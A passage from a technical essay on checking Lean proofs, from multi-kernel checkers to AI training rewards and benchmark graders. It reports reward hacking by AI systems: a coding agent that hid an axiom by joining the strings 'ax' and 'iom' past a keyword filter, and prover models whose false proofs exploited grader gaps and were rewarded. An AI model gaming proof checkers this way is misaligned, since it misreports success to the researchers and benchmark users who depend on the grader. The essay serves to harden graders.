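The two files that nanoda declines are tiny and seem to test unusual numbering in the export format. Lean4Lean's failures are more serious for a judge because they include two of the large tests, `reachability` and `navier-stokes-euler`. Anyone who required Lean4Lean to accept a proof would reject some substantial correct proofs.

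The times are totals across all threads, and nanoda can check several declarations at once, so the actual wait should be shorter than 16 minutes. But nanoda isn't always faster than Lean's kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* reports that it took 1.93 seconds on one small performance test, 31 times as long as Lean's kernel. A grader that requires both kernels should allow enough time for whichever is slower on a given proof.

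A perfect score against invalid proofs mostly shows that a checker rejects known tricks, since the names of several tests, such as `nested-unused-param` and `proj-of-stuck-prop`, match faults that Lean's developers fixed that summer. The Arena's setup for nanoda also counts any failure as a rejection, so a crash on an invalid proof would look like a correct verdict. Even so, nine of the 36 entries accept at least one invalid proof. One of them, rpylean, checks Mathlib in 96 seconds but accepts four invalid proofs, so speed is a poor reason to choose a second kernel.

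### Why two kernels can fail together

Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one in 10,000 bad proofs. If their failures were independent, both would accept only one bad proof in 100 million. There are at least three reasons not to rely on that figure.

The first is that the kernels' developers can make the same mistake. Lean has no complete mathematical specification. Thomas complains in the wager post that its type theory is in effect whatever the kernel accepts, which leaves the official kernel, errors included, as the reference for everyone else. This may be why nanoda accepted the proof that extracted data from a proposition, even though its code is separate from the official kernel's.

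Kernels can also depend on the same software. Lean4Lean is a Lean program and runs on Lean's runtime, so a memory fault there could affect both it and the official kernel. nanoda doesn't depend on that runtime, but Comparator uses the same program, lean4export, to export proofs for both nanoda and Lean's kernel, so a fault in lean4export could give both the wrong input.

The most important reason is that attackers choose their proofs. The figure of one in 100 million applies to bad proofs drawn at random, but Kumar's repository contained a proof built to pass two particular kernels. A missing check in one kernel makes this easier, because the attacker can put whatever the other kernel gets wrong in the unchecked position. The same method would work against any third kernel with a fault the attacker could reach from that position.

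Each additional kernel still makes an attack harder. The Collatz exploit, for example, needed two unrelated bugs. Comparing kernels can also expose bugs before an attacker uses them. In June, Lean (2026) published slides that make this case for the Arena. When two independent kernels disagree about a proof, the disagreement reveals a bug that neither kernel would have revealed alone. But the comparison reveals nothing when both kernels are wrong in the same way, as with the data-extraction bug.

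Using old versions removes much of this protection, as Kumar's proof showed with nanoda. After the Collatz case, Lean (2026), in its note for version 4.32.2, urged people who check potentially malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. A grader that freezes both programs at the start of a long project will still have every bug disclosed during the project, and by then anyone can read how those bugs work.

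Some current work aims to reduce the number of kernels needed. Breitner's lean-inductive-models translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms and catches both of the OpenAI agent's exploits. Carneiro and others are using Lean to prove that Lean4Lean follows the rules of Lean's logic. Nested inductive types, the source of the Collatz bug, are among the last parts they have left to formalise.

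## Using these checks as a training reward or benchmark grader

A fault that takes an expert weeks to find is a small risk when checking one proof but a larger one when grading millions of machine-generated attempts, because an attempt that triggers the fault by luck counts as a success.

### Rare gaps under search and training

Two hypothetical calculations give a sense of scale. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 passes because of a gap in the grader, without proving the theorem. If a model makes 8,192 independent attempts, the probability that at least one passes in this way is

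```text
1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^8192 ≈ 0.56
```

A benchmark that counts a problem as solved when any attempt passes would credit the model with solving more than half of the problems it can't solve. Someone who read 100 of the attempts would have about a 1% chance of seeing one that uses the gap.

Now suppose that a model in training makes 32 attempts at a theorem it can't prove, and one passes falsely. Some training methods subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divide by the standard deviation. The result, called the normalised advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the attempt:

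```text
(1 − 1/32) / √(1/32 × 31/32) ≈ 5.6
```

When half of the attempts at a theorem are valid proofs, each one has an advantage of only 1. If the group of 32 had not included the false success, every attempt would have had the same reward, and the model would have learned nothing from that theorem. In a group of 24, the size *Leanabell-Prover-V2* uses, a single false success would have an advantage of 4.8.

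The rate of one in 10,000 is invented, and a model's attempts at one problem are not independent. But published training methods do have gaps of this kind that a model could exploit. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* rewards single tactics as well as whole proofs. It counts a tactic as verified if Lean doesn't mark it as an error, even if later tactics fail. By that rule, `apply?` would apparently earn credit for closing a goal with a hidden `sorry`. Replay can't correct such a reward, because the kernel checks finished terms, not the separate tactics.

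*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) gives its model a tool that compiles Lean code and returns the result. The tool helps with legitimate proofs, but it also lets a model try several variants of a trick within one attempt, so the number of attempts understates how often the model tests the compiler.

### What a training loop can afford

Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, discussed cost on 7 May 2025 in the thread where Rute proposed an official checker. Bailey thought that full replay suited research papers and high-profile results but not an AI training loop or a website that grades programming exercises. He expected developers to put their own training needs and budgets ahead of any common standard. He also asked whether the DeepSeek fault had only inflated the reported results or had also made the model worse.

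GasStationManager, who built SafeVerify, replied the next day that the model was worse because it sometimes produced invalid proofs and had probably learned to repeat the trick in similar situations. In GasStationManager's words, "the proof checker defines the reward function", and the reward determines what the model learns. Bailey was not convinced that the model had used the loophole often enough to do much harm.

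Rute suggested that outsiders might see only mild cases because a model that discovered `debug.skipKernelTC` would quickly collapse in training, and its developers would never release it. A subtler exploit could go unnoticed. If so, the public record is weak evidence of how often models find the crude exploits during training.

Bailey was right that full replay is slow, taking about half an hour for Mathlib, and GasStationManager was right about the effect of a reward. But a grader can replay only the new module, using compiled imports that it has already checked. Rute called this the "sweet spot", provided that the model can't alter the stored imports, and would reserve full replay for nightly or weekly runs and final results.

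Later measurements support this compromise. Xin and colleagues timed SafeVerify, which replays only the submitted file, and found a median of 10.1 seconds per request. Loading Mathlib repeatedly could account for most of that time, because SafeVerify needs compiled versions of both the trusted statement and the submission. In a separate test on competition proofs, starting a new Lean process for each proof took a median of 5.1 seconds, against 1.05 seconds for a service that kept Mathlib loaded. The two tests used different proofs and machines, so this explanation is a rough inference, but the check takes seconds and better engineering could reduce that.

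Human-led projects make the same compromise. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) describes a Lean library of 1,484 modules about programs on the Ethereum blockchain. A separate process replays each module against its compiled imports, but does not replay Mathlib or Lean's core library. This would expose a theorem in the project's own modules that had skipped the kernel check, but not a tampered copy of Mathlib or a kernel bug.

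A year after the dispute, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, agreed with GasStationManager. They recommend the strictest possible verification in training rewards, along with patched versions of Lean and a check of the axiom list. They also list the `apply?` fault among the problems that Comparator doesn't address. This seems mistaken, because Comparator rejects a submission in which the required theorem is missing.

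### Keyword filters

The simplest defence is to search the submission for forbidden words. *FATE* (2025), a series of algebra benchmarks, removes the comments from each submission and fails it if it contains a word such as `axiom`, `opaque`, `unsafe` or `unsound`. The grader also requires the problem's original definitions, instances and lemma statements to appear unchanged and in the same order. Lean then checks that the file compiles without `sorry`.

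Matching the text stops a model from quietly rewriting the problem, but it doesn't establish what the text means. A model can add an instance that turns `+` into multiplication and still pass, because every original line is present and in the right order.

In *zero-trust AI benchmark*, Hatfield (2026) used a stricter filter to test Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 297 conjectures marked as unsolved. The filter treated warnings as errors, banned 19 words and checked the output of `#print axioms`. One proof passed, apparently solving problem 24 on the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems.

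Paul Lezeau pointed out that the theorem was a trivial upper bound, already in the literature and wrongly marked as open. Johan Commelin recommended Comparator, and Adomas Baliuka noted that some misleading proofs would pass Hatfield's checks. Hatfield withdrew the claim and planned to add Comparator, which he had never come across despite running six AI research queries about verification. Comparator would also have accepted this proof, because the proof was valid and the only error was labeling the theorem as open.

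Xin and colleagues report that two coding agents, Codex and OpenCode, submitted solutions to FormalQualBench that used workarounds in the elaborator to pass a plain build. In one submission, for the Banach–Stone theorem, the code avoided writing `axiom` as one word by joining the strings `"ax"` and `"iom"` while Lean was processing the file. It then declared an axiom and used it to close the goal.

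Xin and colleagues attribute this account to Math Inc, the company behind the benchmark, and don't say which agent wrote the submission. The benchmark's documentation, *FormalQualBench*, doesn't describe the incident but tells users to check every proof with Comparator. The case is good evidence that an agent will sometimes disguise an assumption, but it doesn't establish that training against a Lean grader taught the agent to do so.

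The trick gets past a word filter, but a check of the theorem's axioms catches it because the invented axiom has to appear among them. Xin and colleagues built a similar example in which a macro named `totally_safe_decl` declares an axiom. Their checker rejects it by looking at the axioms the finished theorem uses. A word filter is still useful for rejecting careless submissions early, but passing it is very weak evidence that a proof is valid.

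Graders don't always follow a benchmark's instructions. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) reports ten solved problems from FormalQualBench. It counts a problem as solved if the file builds cleanly, keeps the original theorem signature and uses only the three standard axioms. These conditions would catch the Banach–Stone submission but would miss an unchecked declaration, because they don't include replay. Nothing suggests that any of the ten proofs contains such a declaration.

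The benchmark's sample configuration switches off the second kernel, nanoda, and its instructions install Comparator for Lean 4.28.0, whose kernel has the bug behind the false Collatz disproof. Anyone reusing these settings should turn on an up-to-date version of nanoda.

### AXLE's fast check

AXLE, Axiom Math's cloud service, is an attempt to make a stronger check fast enough for training. Schneidman, Xin and Cummins (2026) announced it in March and wrote that it had helped the company's researchers train new models. By June it had handled more than 500 million requests.

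Axiom Math's `verify_proof` tool compares a submission with a trusted statement. It rejects missing theorems, changed statements, `sorry`, forbidden axioms and `unsafe` declarations, and runs each request in its own sandbox. It is fast partly because it assumes the kernel has already checked every declaration. The tool's documentation, *verify_proof*, calls this a known limitation that the company doesn't expect to address, and directs people with untrusted code to slower tools.

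Xin and colleagues describe the trade-off as suitable for cooperating clients, but they also present reinforcement learning as a main use for the service. The researcher who sends the request may be cooperating, but training rewards the model for anything that passes. If the model happened to find a way to add an unchecked declaration, its proof would pass `verify_proof` and the model would be rewarded.

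The company's own measurements suggest a better arrangement. In Xin and colleagues' comparison on 1,000 production requests, with four running at a time, `verify_proof` had a median time of 0.97 seconds, SafeVerify 10.1 seconds and Comparator 95.7 seconds. Most submissions were wrong, and `verify_proof` accepted only 58 or 59 of them. A grader doesn't need to replay a proof it has already rejected, so it could use `verify_proof` first and a slower checker only on what passes:

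| Checks on the 1,000 requests | Estimated time on one machine |
|---|---|
| `verify_proof` only | 39 minutes |
| `verify_proof`, then SafeVerify on 58 accepted proofs | 48 minutes |
| `verify_proof`, then Comparator on 58 accepted proofs | 76 minutes |
| SafeVerify on everything | 2.6 hours |
| Comparator on everything | 10.7 hours |

Each estimate is the number of requests divided by the tool's measured throughput, assuming that accepted proofs take as long as the average request. The saving shrinks as a model improves. If half of the submissions passed, adding Comparator would bring the total to about six hours.

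This order also avoids most of Comparator's timeouts, because the published counts imply that `verify_proof` had accepted at most one of the 62 requests that Comparator didn't finish. Replaying every accepted proof with SafeVerify would have added about a quarter to the total time, so Bailey's objection to the time strict checking takes is much weaker for training.

SafeVerify rejected seven submissions that the other two tools accepted. Each used private helper definitions, which Lean stores under names that include the module's name. The trusted file and the submission had different module names, so SafeVerify reported the helpers as missing. A grader can avoid these false rejections by giving both modules the same name or by keeping private declarations out of the trusted file.

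The comparison matched statements literally, whereas the documented default also accepts statements that are definitionally equal. The tool ignores errors and forbidden axioms in theorems listed under `permitted_sorries`, so a training reward should leave that list empty. According to the documentation, name patterns should not be used to permit native evaluation in untrusted code, because an attacker could give a false axiom a matching name.

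AXLE's slower Comparator endpoint, *comparator*, is a poor substitute. It supports only Lean 4.21.0, which has the Collatz bug, and it isn't in AXLE's public list of tools. A developer who wants Comparator in a training loop is better off running a current version locally.

### Limiting what a model can submit

A grader can remove many exploits by restricting submissions. By default, `verify_proof` discards the submission's import lines and uses its own. Its sandbox blocks network access and prevents the submission from writing files. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that a benchmark specify which tactics it allows and keep each model's exact proof.

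The strongest restriction is to write the theorem statement in advance and accept only a proof. The model then can't put an instance, a macro or a changed definition before the statement. However, a grader that pastes the model's text after `:= by` doesn't enforce this restriction, because the text could finish the proof and start a new command on the next line. Even if the text is confined to a single proof, it can run a metaprogram through the `run_tac` tactic.

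The grader should therefore parse the text, confirm that it contains only one proof, and check each tactic against a list of permitted ones. Listing permitted tactics is safer than listing banned ones because the grader then rejects anything the list's author didn't foresee. A permitted list also works better on a single proof than on a whole file, because new syntax requires a separate command, so a proof alone can't change the grammar that the grader chose.

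This restriction prevents the model from defining new concepts or stating separate lemmas. Competition problems rarely need new definitions, and `have` steps inside a proof can replace many lemmas. Research-level proofs often need both, so a grader for them has to accept whole files and rely on comparison and replay. Short proofs also need those checks, even with limits on the input, because the DeepSeek proofs used only ordinary tactics.

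### What an audit of tree search found

Vamshi and Yang audited the accepted proofs from a search that uses Lean in its reward. The search builds a tree of proof plans in English. In each of four rounds, a decomposer model suggests four next steps, and a generator writes complete Lean proofs based on each one. A critic rates each step five times, and the search adds the average rating, between 0 and 1, to the fraction of that step's proofs that compile without a detected `sorry`.

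The search uses this reward to choose which plan to extend, with the formula

```text
average reward + √2 × √(ln(visits to parent) / visits to this plan)
```

The first term favours plans that have done well, and the second favours plans the search has rarely tried. A false success raises the first term. If each step has two proofs, one false pass adds 0.5 to the reward, the same as 50 of the critic's 100 points.

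After the search, Vamshi and Yang added `#print axioms` to every proof that had compiled and ran Lean again. They removed any proof that depended on `sorryAx`. All of these came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on PutnamBench:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved before the audit | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
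| Separate attempts | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

The audit found no such proofs from the other two models, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover, or on the other three benchmarks. On one physics benchmark, DeepSeek's model produced the suspicious pattern for one of 200 problems, but none of those attempts compiled.

Tree search produced more false successes than separate attempts, but also more real ones. With 128 attempts, both rose by a factor of about 2.4 or 2.5. These figures are consistent with the search amplifying whatever the grader accepts, without producing exploits disproportionately. They come from a single run on 659 problems, and Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the difference to the search. A better test would rerun the search with the axiom check inside the reward, to show how many of the 19 problems it could have solved if false successes hadn't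 misdirected it.

Vamshi and Yang attribute the bad proofs to the fault that affected DeepSeek, and report that it persists in Lean 4.15.0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also treat versions before 4.20.0 as affected. But the example that Vamshi and Yang print doesn't fit the DeepSeek fault well. That fault required an undeclared universe level as well as `apply?`, and the example is an ordinary proof about natural numbers with nothing that would leave a universe level open. The DeepSeek fault also kept the theorem out of the environment, whereas here `#print axioms` found the theorem and listed `sorryAx`. More likely, Lean issued its usual `sorry` warning and the grader didn't scan for it. The proofs are invalid in either case, but if the grader missed the warning, upgrading Lean would not fix the problem.

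The paper also calls its method a kernel-level audit, although `#print axioms` doesn't recheck any proof. Because the audit removed only proofs that used `sorryAx`, it kept any proofs that relied on another non-standard axiom.

### How many proofs to audit

Even a small audit would have exposed this problem. With 128 separate attempts per problem, 8 of the 18 accepted proofs were bad, so checking five at random would have had about a 97% chance of finding at least one. Rarer faults need much larger samples. If one accepted proof in 1,000 is false, an auditor has to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding one.

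Random audits do little to deter exploits during training. If the grader rechecks 10% of accepted proofs and gives a caught exploit a reward of 0, the exploit still earns 0.9 on average. Audits are better for finding gaps in the regular checks. The auditor should start with theorems the model has solved for the first time, because a false success there has an unusually large advantage and there is no earlier genuine proof to compare it with.

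Rute observed that a disagreement between a fast check and a strict one reveals either a bug or an exploit. A developer who finds one should stop rewarding the pattern, search the log for earlier uses, and go back to a saved version of the model from before the first use. The search is possible only if the log contains the accepted proofs, not just their scores.

### Which checks to run

A benchmark's maintainers also need to check the problems before anyone submits a proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic tests on 13 versions of five benchmarks and found 398 faults that they could certify mechanically, such as false statements and contradictory assumptions. One problem in CombiBench assumed that a sequence had no period smaller than `N`, but it defined "period" in a way that made 0 a period of every sequence. The assumptions contradicted each other, so a model could prove any conclusion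 from them. Training on such a problem rewards a model for looking for contradictions in the question.

An earlier edition of Lean's manual recommended Comparator for high-stakes cases, mainly proof marketplaces and prize competitions. A newer edition adds unaligned AI to the list and also recommends external checkers. Where possible, the table lists first the checks that are faster or rule out more, so that the slow ones run only on proofs that have passed the rest.

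| Use | Checks, in order | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Your own proof | 1. Build without errors or `sorry` warnings<br>2. Print the theorem's axioms<br>3. Replay the project's modules before publishing | Lean and Mathlib versions; axiom list |
| Training reward | 1. Test the problems for contradictions and false statements<br>2. Fix the statement and imports, and restrict the submission if possible<br>3. Build in a sandbox with a time limit<br>4. Check that the theorem exists, matches the trusted statement and uses only permitted axioms<br>5. Replay the new module for every attempt that passes<br>6. Run Comparator with a second kernel on first-time solves and a random sample | Source of every accepted attempt; result and time of each check; reason for each rejection; disagreements between checks; acceptance rate for each theorem and saved model |
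| Public benchmark | 1. Have people review the problem statements<br>2. Run Comparator with two current kernels on every claimed solution<br>3. Read surprising solutions and a random sample of the rest<br>4. Repeat the checks after a relevant kernel fix | Exact problem version; submission; checker settings and versions; number of attempts; rejected and timed-out solutions |
| Prize or famous conjecture | 1. Publish a trusted statement and have experts read it and its definitions<br>2. Run Comparator with two current kernels on a clean machine<br>3. Run further independent kernels on the exported proof<br>4. Print unusual definitions as source code and see whether Lean accepts them again<br>5. Have experts examine the argument before announcing the result | Everything needed to repeat the check, including source, exported proof, file hashes, software versions and each kernel's output |
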